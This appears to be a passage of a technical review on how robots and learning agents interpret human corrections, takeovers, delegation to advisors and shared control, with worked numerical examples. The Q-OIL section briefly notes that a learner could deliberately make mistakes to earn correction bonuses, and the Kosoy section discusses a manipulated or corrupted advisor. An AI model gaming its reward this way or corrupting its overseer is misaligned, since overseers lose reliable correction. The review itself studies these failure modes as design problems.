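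The learner instead bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path she wants. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as height above the table. After each push, the learner updates the weights θ by the rule

θ(new) = θ(old) + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

Here ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the bent one, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the step size. If the heights add up to 20 on the planned path and 15 on the bent one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.5. The robot then plans a lower path for the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule as an approximation to Bayesian inference about a noisily rational person. If she doesn't push, the two paths are identical and the weights stay the same, so the robot learns nothing from the absence of a correction.

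Ten people tried the learning robot and a conventional one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing, and got closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot, but they didn't find it more predictable.

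The study compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that didn't, so it doesn't show whether pushes are more informative than demonstrations. The researchers also chose the goals, showed the participants the right path and gave the robot the relevant features. In a real kitchen, a push that lowers the mug might also move it towards a laptop, and the update rule would then change the weights on both features. Bajcsy and colleagues note that a robot with more features would have to find out which ones the person meant to correct.

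### Takeovers of uneven quality

Recent methods for training robots no longer assume that a takeover shows the right action. In the *Q-OIL* study of eight supervisors, the fully trained robot often preferred a different action from the one the person had taken in the same state, although both usually completed the task. One might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right. A person can therefore take over because they have a different plan, not because they disagree about what matters.

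*Q-OIL* adds a bonus to the reward for the person's corrections, which encourages the robot to try them without forcing it to copy them. If the bonus counted towards the value of earlier steps, the robot would learn to make mistakes so that the person would correct it. The method prevents this by calculating the value of later steps without the bonus. Its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods. This comparison provides little evidence of how much takeovers add to demonstrations alone, and the scores for RLIF are more direct evidence.

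Corrections can also be good in one respect and careless in another. *BEE* (2026) predicts how consistent a person's corrections are along each dimension of movement, and keeps the robot close to them only along the consistent ones. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that, with humanoid robots, a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hand jump and degrade what follows. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) therefore also lets the operator make small adjustments while the robot's policy stays in charge.

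### Late, tired and inattentive supervisors

A supervisor's silence is weaker evidence of approval when she may not be watching. Suppose a robot learner starts with a 50% probability that she minds the noise of vacuuming. When she is paying attention, she takes over to stop it 90% of the time if she minds and 5% of the time if she doesn't. A takeover then raises the probability that she minds to 95%, and silence lowers it to 10%. If she is paying attention only half the time, a takeover still raises the probability to 95%, but silence lowers it only to 36%.

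Repeated silence makes this worse if her lapses of attention are long. Suppose she is equally likely to be watching all evening or out of the room all evening. After five silent occasions, the probability is still 36%, the same as after one. A learner that assumed she was always watching would put it below 1 in 70,000. People also tend to give a robot less feedback as a session goes on, and a learner could easily mistake her fatigue for its own improvement.

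Late takeovers create a different problem, because the learner may treat the wrong action as the mistake. People in the *Q-OIL* study tended to take over when progress stalled, and the robot's action just before a takeover fell hardly further short of the best available action than its actions at other times. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor that follows this pattern as with real people. The rankings matched less well with a simulated supervisor that reacts to single bad actions. Six methods are a small sample, and the researchers had tuned the simulated supervisor to human data.

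This favours methods that spread the blame over several steps. Spencer and colleagues do so directly, and report that performance gradually falls to about that of HG-DAgger if the number of steps is badly chosen. RLIF uses reinforcement learning to carry the penalty back to earlier steps. But no such method helps if the supervisor can't react in time to prevent harm, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using HG-DAgger in those settings.

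Supervisors also differ in how much they tolerate before stepping in. Spencer and colleagues varied this tolerance in simulation and found that learning was fastest at intermediate levels. A supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the learner out of situations it needed to experience, and one who almost never stepped in taught it very little. They acknowledge that their method works when the supervisor is consistent, and that she must still stay alert.

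When the operator makes no correction, one safeguard is to check whether the task succeeded. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) collects only corrected runs that end in success, so the stretches without corrections at least didn't ruin the task. This helps when success is easy to define, as it is for folding a box, but it would not reveal that the operator disliked how the robot folded it.

Another approach is to ignore silence, as the ellipsoid algorithm does. If the demonstrator overlooks a mistake, she loses some reward, but the learner draws no false conclusion. If she objects to something trivial and then demonstrates an optimal policy, the learner still keeps the true reward function when it cuts the ellipsoid. The algorithm is vulnerable to bad demonstrations, though. If her demonstration is worse than what the learner was already doing, the learner can discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains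 the true reward function. This is a real risk, because in the *Q-OIL* study people's corrections did not consistently improve the robot's chances of completing the task.

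## Letting the learner decide when to hand over

A supervisor who corrects a robot has to keep watching it, and the robot can easily misinterpret the absence of a correction. If the robot decides when to hand over control, she can do other things until it calls her, and it can infer that she is paying attention when she acts. But the robot then has to recognise the situations in which it needs her help.

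### When a handover is worth its price

Every handover takes some of the demonstrator's time, and she may make a mistake. For example, the person choosing between tea and coffee makes the drink she prefers 80% of the time. Suppose she loses 1 if she gets the wrong drink and 0.1 if she has to make the drink herself. After seeing her make tea once, the learner is 80% sure that she prefers tea. If it makes tea, her expected loss is 0.2. If it hands over, her expected loss is 0.3, so on the last morning the learner should make tea.

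With three mornings left, the learner should hand over. If she makes tea again, the learner becomes 94% sure that she prefers tea and can make it from then on. If she makes coffee, the learner's confidence returns to 50%, and it should hand over once more before deciding. This plan gives her an expected loss of 0.54 over the three mornings, compared with 0.6 if the learner makes tea every time. With only two mornings left, handing over first would raise her expected loss from 0.4 to 0.44.

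This calculation quickly becomes unmanageable with many states and many possible reward functions. Most methods use a simpler rule and hand over whenever some measure of risk or uncertainty crosses a threshold.

### Delegating with an unknown reward function

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Vanessa Kosoy, proves a guarantee for such a rule. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the learner knows neither. In the main step of the proof, the learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible reward function.

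At each step, the learner calculates the expected loss of every action, which is how much less value it would yield than the best action, averaged over the hypotheses. If some action has an expected loss below a threshold, the learner acts. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor and observes what the advisor does. It then updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

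A lemma shows that the learner can't go on delegating without learning something. Under every hypothesis, the advisor takes the best action most often, and takes the others less often the greater their loss. If every action has a substantial expected loss, the best action must differ between hypotheses, so the hypotheses predict different choices by the advisor. Her choice therefore provides at least a minimum amount of mutual information about which hypothesis is true.

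This limits the number of delegations, because the learner can't gain more information than it lacks. With eight hypotheses, it lacks 3 bits. If each delegation provides at least 0.16 bits on average, the expected number of delegations is at most 19.

The minimum depends on the threshold. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and each favours a different action by Δ. A Boltzmann advisor's choice provides 0.16 bits if βΔ is 1, but only 0.0018 bits if βΔ is 0.1. A learner with a threshold a tenth as large may therefore have to delegate about 90 times as often.

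### Where the two-thirds comes from

A comment published with the essay derives the best threshold by balancing two losses. Here t is the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible, and all values are scaled so that the highest possible total is 1. The threshold is written as t^(−1/x)/β, where x is still to be chosen.

The learner acts alone on most of the t steps and loses at most about the threshold each time, which adds up to t^(1−1/x)/β. For small gaps, the information from a delegation is proportional to (β × threshold)², or t^(−2/x), so there can be about t^(2/x) delegations. The learner loses about 1/β on each one, because an advisor with rationality β seldom makes mistakes much worse than that, so the total loss from delegation is about t^(2/x)/β.

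A larger x increases the first loss and reduces the second. The exponents are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3 and makes both losses of the order of t^(2/3)/β. They vanish as the horizon grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The number of delegations is also of the order of t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the learner would delegate 100 of the first 1,000 steps, or 10,000 of the first million. Under passive observation, the advisor would have to act on every step.

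### What the advisor must be like

The advisor can be quite careless about small things and still meet the requirement that β grow with the horizon, because the total value is at most 1 and a single step is therefore worth only about 1/t. Kosoy's example has three actions: one leads into a trap with no reward ever again, one gives a reward of 0, and one gives a reward of 1.

If t is 1,000 and β is 100, the advisor takes the rewarding action about 52% of the time and the useless one about 48%. Her chance of stepping into the trap is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If she made every choice, she would collect about half the available reward. The learner can find out which action she takes most often and then always take that action, collecting nearly all of the reward over a long horizon.

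The assumption is therefore mild for everyday choices but extreme for fatal ones. It's hard to see how anyone could check that a person's error rate falls exponentially with the stakes.

The advisor may also be wrong about the environment. Kosoy shows that the learner can still approach the best performance achievable given the advisor's beliefs, if the learner's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. This is arguably the most we can ask for, because no learner can guarantee that it will avoid a trap that neither it nor its advisor can recognise.

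Someone could also manipulate or replace the advisor, or tamper with the channel that carries her choices. Kosoy calls such states corrupt and puts no restriction on what the advisor does in them. The theorem assumes that the learner can avoid corruption for a long time with little loss, and that until corruption happens, the advisor acts as if the learner would do the worst possible thing afterwards. She therefore treats corruption like a trap, and the learner learns to be cautious from her. Kosoy considers the second assumption much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the learner may know enough to detect it and continue without her.

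Like other guarantees about regret, this one does not ensure that the learner identifies the reward function, because the learner stops asking once it believes one action is good enough.

### Asking only whether an action is safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires much less of the advisor, but its learner already knows the reward of every state. The learner doesn't know how actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state she must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. When no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses at random can meet these conditions.

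The learner regularly draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them. Otherwise, the action might be a trap, and the learner delegates to the advisor.

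Kosoy proves this for finite Markov decision processes with N hypotheses. With a horizon of t = 1/(1 − γ), the regret is on the order of t^(3/4) and, with high probability, the number of delegations is on the order of t^(1/4). For t = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. The regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. If the remaining constants are around 1, the bound is informative only for horizons of more than a trillion steps.

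### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A learner that never asks for help has to find out about dangers by trying things. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that explores enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated, unless its environment offers near-maximal rewards forever. The paper counts an agent as incapacitated if it loses any further opportunity to be destroyed. Their alternative agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over goes to zero.

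In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the agent's predicted value to decide when it hands over control. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a lot to lose. It hands over to a mentor for one step whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over for longer stretches at random, starting one with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

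Over T steps, this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of them. The mentor has to know a safe action but needn't recognise every dangerous one. The agent observes its own rewards, so it relies on the mentor for safety and good strategies, not for evidence about a hidden reward function.

### Imitators that ask less as they learn

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that only copies the demonstrator. It keeps a list of possible models of how she acts and ignores any that are far less probable than the better ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and hands over to her the rest of the time. If one remaining model gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the learner makes tea with probability 0.6, makes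 coffee with probability 0.2, and hands over with probability 0.2.

As the models begin to agree, the remaining probability shrinks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, so handovers become increasingly rare. They also show that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. These results hold in any environment and without resets, but only if the demonstrator's true policy is on the list.

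They tried the method on an invented travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations and leave if the recommendations don't match their tastes. The learner started with about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for an average of 487 recommendations, about 4% of those needed, and no client left. The method did far better than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes exceeds 10⁴⁴ with these settings.

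### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Listing every possible model is impractical in most real environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

This assumption alone isn't enough. The paper divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them, and over time the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe. Any learner that asks questions at a rate falling to zero can face this problem, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

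The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn when mistakes are harmless. The learner weights the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers, then uses one to choose a possible action. It takes that action if the mentor has done the same in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps them small. As the number of steps grows, the learner's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

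Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where the learner must also earn a high reward. If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions over T steps are on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1 and a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions before constants, compared with 100,000 under the 2024 bound. For n = 10, the learner would ask on more than half of the steps. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and the researchers say it isn't ready for practical use.

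They contrast their result with Kosoy's, which covers a finite number of states and hypotheses. Kosoy's learner can become optimal with a suboptimal advisor, whereas theirs is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. Their learner never observes a reward or tries to infer one. Its guarantee holds for every reward function that satisfies the assumptions, so asking for help can make a machine safe even if the machine never learns what the mentor values.

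If no mentor is available, the learner may still be able to abstain from acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. If every input is far from anything the learner knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

### Triggers for robots

Robots that learn by imitation use simpler signals to decide when to hand over. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts that it would, the demonstrator drives, and only those moments are added to the training data. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and drove more laps without crashing. The demonstrator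 was a program with full knowledge of the track, so the result doesn't show how well a person would take over at short notice.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that no single threshold for disagreement between learner and demonstrator is right everywhere. A small steering error that is harmless in the middle of an empty road is dangerous next to a wall. Their learner, made up of several neural networks, acts only when the networks agree with each other and their average action is close to the demonstrator's. Disagreement among the networks suggests that the state is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous if the demonstrator usually keeps away from danger.

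In a simulated running task, the agreement condition alone produced a better learner than the closeness condition alone, for the same loss of safety during training. Using both worked best. But the closeness condition requires the demonstrator to name an action even when the learner ends up acting, so this rule saves her less work than SafeDAgger's prediction.

Frequent calls for a few seconds of help can tire a demonstrator more than rare, longer ones. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues in which the robot hands over control when the predicted error exceeds one threshold and takes it back only when the error falls below a lower one. The demonstrator acts on more steps in total, but the robot interrupts her less often. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases handovers on both novelty and risk, and takes into account a budget for the demonstrator's help.

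Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating uncertainty, offers another way to choose a threshold. Suppose the robot has recorded how uncertain it was before each of 99 past mistakes. If it sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these uncertainty values, its next mistake has a 95% chance of triggering a handover. This holds only if the next mistake comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Retraining changes the robot's mistakes, so it would have to keep recalibrating.

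### Asking for part of a task

In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), the learner infers a reward function from demonstrations, some of which it requests. A person first demonstrates the whole task once or twice and marks subgoals that every good solution passes through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The learner then attempts each part. If it doesn't reach the next subgoal within the minimum number of steps plus an allowance, it asks for a demonstration of that part only. It also uses its failures as examples of what to avoid.

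The researchers tested this on grids of up to 32 × 32 cells and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. The learner needed fewer demonstrated steps than either standard maximum-entropy IRL or an interactive version that required a new demonstration of the whole task after each failure. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the 16 × 16 one. A shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, and people chose only the subgoals, so the study doesn't measure how much human effort the method saves.

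Pan and colleagues judged the learner by how quickly it completed the task, not by the reward function it inferred. They note that their method tends to assign higher rewards to states that appear more often in demonstrations, which is why they want more demonstrations around subgoals. This can help a robot get through a doorway. But if its owner walks through the doorway only to reach the kitchen, a robot that asks for many demonstrations there could wrongly infer that she values being in the doorway.

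The robot also hands over only after it has failed. This suits tasks that it can safely attempt again, but is no use when the first failure is fatal.

### Uncertain actions and uncertain rewards

SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger hand control to the demonstrator when the learner's next action may not match the demonstrator's. In delegative IRL, the learner hands over control when it could lose too much by acting. Either condition can be met without the other.

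Suppose the owner has two identical mugs and takes either one at random. A robot that always takes the left mug will differ from her half the time, so if it hands over whenever it predicts disagreement, it may keep calling her. If the robot has learned that she doesn't care which mug she gets, its expected loss is zero and it has no reason to call. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would also stop asking once its models all predicted that she chooses at random. A group of networks that minimise squared error could fail differently. They could all predict the same average of her movements, and the robot would reach between the mugs. Menda and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action in each state.

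The two triggers can also disagree the other way, as with the trolley of glass jars. Suppose the owner never has an accident when she pushes it herself. She then takes the short route past the cellar stairs whatever the jars are worth to her. The robot can predict this perfectly, so a trigger based on her next action would not make it call her. But if the robot has a 16% risk of an accident when it pushes, and doesn't know whether she values an accident at −5 or −20, its expected loss is 0.6 whichever route it picks, the same as in the earlier example. A trigger based on expected loss would make it call her.

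If she responds by pushing the trolley herself, the jars are safe, but the robot learns nothing about their value and will call her again on the next trip. Kosoy's lemma doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an action has the same effect whether the learner or the advisor takes it. The robot would do better to keep pushing and let her choose the route, because her choice then depends on how bad an accident would be for her.

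## Blending a person's commands with the machine's

In shared autonomy, every movement depends on both the person and the robot, whereas they make different decisions when the robot pushes the trolley and its owner picks the route. Shared autonomy is useful when a person knows what she wants to do but has trouble doing it, for example because she has little use of her arms and controls a robot arm with a joystick or headrest switches. The robot can plan the movement, but it has to infer from her commands which object she wants.

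### From a command to a movement

Suppose a cup stands to the left of the arm and a jar to the right, and the robot starts by assigning each a 50% probability of being the object she wants. Her commands point towards the object she wants 80% of the time, so the update works as it did for tea and coffee. One push to the right raises the jar's probability to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. These updated probabilities are the robot's posterior over goals.

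This is IRL with a very short list of candidate reward functions, one for each object. The robot can infer only which one is correct, which is at most one bit for two objects and 2.3 bits for five. It doesn't learn why she wants the jar or how much she would mind getting the cup. If she wants something not on the list, the probabilities still sum to 1, and the robot may become confident about the wrong object. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, mention a method by Zurek and colleagues that treats a poor fit with every known task as a sign that the list needs a new one.

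The robot then has to decide how far to act on its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier systems follow the same formula, which they call policy blending:

executed command = (1 − α)U + αP.

U is the person's command, P is the command the robot would choose for the predicted goal, and α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. The rule that sets α is called arbitration. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction.

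How much control the robot takes depends heavily on the exact rule for setting α. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) let α rise from 0 to a maximum of 0.7 as the probability of the most likely goal rises from 1.2/n to 1.4/n, where n is the number of goals. With two objects, the upper threshold is 70%, so the 80% probability after a single push to the right would give the robot its full share. With five objects, the upper threshold is only 28%, so the robot can supply most of the movement even when the person probably wants something else.

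In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa compared two arbitration rules. Eight students moved their own arms to make a robot reach for the farther of two objects. The timid rule increased the robot's share of control as its confidence grew, but never gave it full control. The aggressive rule gave the robot full control once its confidence passed a minimum. The robot aimed for the correct object in half the tasks. In the other half, it aimed for the nearest object, which was the wrong one at first, and its confidence was high only because that object was near.

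Tasks took 30 seconds longer on average when the robot aimed for the wrong object, and in those cases the timid rule was clearly better. When the task was hard and the prediction correct, every student was faster with the aggressive rule. When the task was easy and the prediction correct, the times were similar and opinions were split, because some students wanted to feel in control. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much help people want. Several students also said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they no longer trusted the aggressive rule and couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

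### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that predicts first and blends afterwards gives little help until it is confident. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, plan with the whole posterior over goals. They treat the goal as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a special case of the assistance game, where two players share a reward function that only the human knows. Finding the best plan would take too much computation, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. For each goal, the robot calculates how much reward the rest of the task would bring after each possible action, assuming that goal is known. It then averages these rewards over the posterior and takes the action with the highest average.

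Suppose the cup is four steps ahead and one to the left, and the jar is four steps ahead and one to the right. A step forward leaves four steps to go, whichever object the person wants. A step to the right leaves four if she wants the jar and six if she wants the cup, or five on average if both are equally likely. The robot therefore moves forward before she has given any command. Even when it is 94% sure that she wants the jar, a step to the right leaves 4.12 steps on average, so it still goes forward and puts off turning until the end, when she may have given more commands.

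In a user study, people using this method finished tasks faster and with less input than with a standard method that predicts the person's goal and then blends the commands. Their ratings were mixed because some disliked giving up control for speed. The study measured how well the assistance worked, which depends only partly on inferring the goal. In the example, the robot takes four useful steps without inferring anything.

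### A copilot that learns what commands mean

Both methods need a list of goals and a model of how the person steers. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped these requirements. Their learner, the copilot, treats the commands of the person, the pilot, as one more sensor reading. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action, given the pilot's command and the state of the vehicle. During training it receives a reward with a known part, such as a penalty for tilting, and a part that depends on whether the pilot reached her goal. The copilot has to work out from her commands where she wants to go, but because it is given this reward, it doesn't have to infer a reward function from her behaviour.

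The copilot takes the action most similar to the pilot's command among those that are good enough, rather than the one with the highest value, because people steer by watching what their commands do. Suppose the worst action has a value of 0 and the best a value of 10. With a tolerance of 0.6, any action worth at least 4 is good enough. The copilot would carry out a pilot's action worth 5, but would replace one worth 3 with the most similar action worth at least 4.

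Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Only the pilot could see the flags. Flying alone, the copilot landed in the right place 3% of the time. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded 15% of the time alone and 29% with the copilot, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The copilot also raised the success rate of a simulated pilot that made random errors from 15% to 24%.

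A copilot that only steadied the craft would also have helped, so these improvements don't prove that the copilot had inferred the landing site. Better evidence comes from a third simulated pilot, which fired the side thrusters towards the site but never used the main engine, so it always crashed when flying alone. With a copilot trained on its commands, it landed correctly 46% of the time, compared with at most 10% with copilots trained on other pilots' commands or on none. The same combination succeeded only 6% of the time in another test, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the comparison suggests that the copilot had learned to interpret this pilot's unusual commands, and that inferring a pilot's goal from a command requires knowing how that pilot steers.

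Making fewer assumptions can worsen performance. With the slow pilot, the copilot did better when it had a list of possible landing sites and used Bayesian inference with an approximately correct model of the pilot.

Twelve people then flew 30 landings alone and 30 with the copilot. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. People flying with the copilot also landed in the right place more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often.

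### Help that hides the evidence

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe the loop between prediction and user behaviour as a challenge for shared control. The robot's prediction changes how it helps, its help changes what the person does, and the robot uses her behaviour to make its next prediction.

Suppose the robot assigns a 94% probability to its user wanting the jar and starts moving towards it, and she lets go of the joystick. If she lets go 90% of the time when the robot is heading for the right object and 30% of the time when it isn't, each step without a command triples the odds in favour of the jar. Five such steps raise the odds from about 16:1 to almost 4,000:1. But she may have found that steering makes little difference, and now let go 90% of the time either way. Her silence then provides no information, and the probability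 should stay at 94%. A robot that still tripled the odds at each step would reach almost 4,000:1 while heading for the wrong object on about one trip in 17.

This problem differs from that of the inattentive supervisor, because the person may be watching closely and still have given up.

Aronson and Short tested whether people steer differently when a program helps them. Their 24 participants used arrow keys to move a spiked ball around a screen and pop bubbles. In one round they controlled the ball directly, and in another the program averaged their commands with its own. In a third, the program moved the ball by itself and used their commands only to infer which bubble they wanted.

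Participants popped the most bubbles when the program was in full control, but their commands were then the least meaningful. Ten described pressing keys more or less at random, compared with one under direct control, and eight described giving hardly any input, compared with none. One said they had ended up "mashing the arrow keys". With equal blending, participants more often steered towards a cluster of bubbles and left the precise movements to the program. The recorded key presses supported these accounts, since participants changed direction less as the program's share of control grew.

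In the third round, commands served only as evidence, and people became careless with them. The game may exaggerate this effect because every bubble was worth the same number of points, so players had little reason to tell the program which one they wanted. Someone who wants the jar but gets the cup has more reason to keep steering.

The change can also be harmless. Reddy and colleagues had four people fly a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. When people flew alone, they gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they first turned the drone towards the object, which provided the information the copilot lacked, and then left most of the flying to it.

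People also adapt to help they don't want. In a second study by Aronson and Short, 30 people used a joystick to pick up one of two cups with a robot arm, while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards places with no cup. They succeeded in 35% of the first 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. With more practice at the same difficulty, they improved slightly.

To succeed, participants had to push against the robot, which can mislead a learner. Suppose the robot and the person have equal shares of control, the robot pulls the arm to the left, and she wants to go straight ahead. She has to push to the right to cancel the pull. A learner that ignores its own contribution will infer that she wants something on the right. A learner that models her as aware of the pull can interpret the push correctly, as long as its estimate of what she expects is right. Some participants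 also moved the arm around just to see how it responded, and those movements didn't point towards any goal.

A robot can also mistake its own movement for evidence of the person's goal. Gopinath and Argall's method raises the probability of a goal when the arm is close to it, even though the robot may have supplied up to 70% of the command that moved the arm there. This risks the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

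Some robots deliberately change what the person does. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) guides its user towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against her preference, while trying to keep her trust. If she goes along, her commands show that she is willing to adapt, but a learner inferring her reward function from them could easily conclude that she prefers the robot's strategy.

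### What to do when she stops steering

Designers have to decide how the machine should interpret a missing command. Gopinath and Argall compared three methods of inferring a user's goal. When the user gives no command, a method based on the distance covered so far hardly changes the probability it assigns to each goal. A standard Bayesian method that allows for the user changing goals drifts towards whichever goals its assumptions favour in the long run. Their own method drifts back to equal probabilities, so old commands gradually lose their influence.

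In 500 simulated runs with three to five goals, the Bayesian method and the researchers' own method each identified the correct goal 87% of the time, compared with 59% for the distance-based method. But the researchers left the silent periods out of this score, and the simulated user's silences were random. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a robot should interpret a real person who stops steering.

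In Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, the copilot had full control whenever the player pressed nothing, and a separate key meant "do nothing". A player could thus show whether they were leaving the decision to the copilot or wanted the engines off. Pressing nothing is still ambiguous, though, because a player who has given up on influencing the copilot also presses nothing.

A machine can share control without guessing the person's goal. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall describe a program that blocks or replaces a pilot's commands only to keep the craft safe and stable. It significantly increased the rate at which 20 people completed manoeuvres in a simulated lander. The researchers then trained a network to copy the successful flights, which included situations that many pilots could not have handled alone. However, the network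 learned from the commands the program carried out, which weren't always the ones the pilot gave. If a pilot would have accepted more risk to arrive sooner, the program removed much of the evidence of that preference.

### Making commands easier to tell apart

A robot can also try to get more informative commands before it takes over. Gopinath and Argall's robot arm can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a joystick controls only two of these at once, so the user switches between five control modes, or seven if she uses head switches. If the cup and the jar stand side by side at the same height, an up or down command fits both equally well. A sideways command that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information about which one she wants.

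Their algorithm chooses the mode in which the next command should reveal the most about her goal. For each type of movement, it simulates a command in both directions and predicts the new goal probabilities. A movement scores higher if it would make one goal very likely, put that goal well ahead of the second most likely, spread all the probabilities apart, and keep separating them if the movement continued. The algorithm then selects the mode with the highest total score. Like the learner that chooses mazes for a demonstrator, the robot changes the situation so that it can learn more from her choice.

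Eight people tried this on two tasks. In one, they reached for one of five objects. In the other, they poured out a cup and put it down in one of two places. They could switch modes themselves or press a button to get the mode the algorithm recommended. The researchers compared these trials with others in which people made every switch themselves.

People using the head switches pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could ask for a recommendation, but with the joystick, the presses needed to request one cancelled out the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with recommendations and 94 of 96 without, so recommendations did not appear to make success more likely.

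The study provides little evidence that recommendations made people's goals easier to infer. It did not report how often or how quickly the robot identified the right goal. The closest measure is the robot's average share of control, which rose with its confidence. That share was 0.27 with recommendations and 0.25 without, which was not a significant difference. People sometimes requested a mode and then switched out of it without giving a command, perhaps because they didn't understand how it would help the robot. The algorithm also took 2 to 2.5 seconds to make each recommendation. Most participants preferred having the option, but only half found it user-friendly.

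The robot can also make commands more informative by moving closer to the objects. Suppose the cup and the jar are 20 cm apart. The directions to them differ by only 11 degrees from a metre away, but by 53 degrees from 20 cm away, so it is much easier to tell which one the person is pushing towards. Hindsight optimisation would move the robot closer anyway, because this shortens the path to both objects.

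Sometimes the most informative movement is a detour. If the cup stands directly behind the jar, moving the arm to one side would separate the directions to the two objects but lengthen both paths. Hindsight optimisation plans as if the robot will learn the goal after its next step, whatever that step is, so it never takes a detour just to gain information. A robot that also planned to gain information might take the detour to prompt an early command, but its movement would be slower.

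### When the person misjudges the machine

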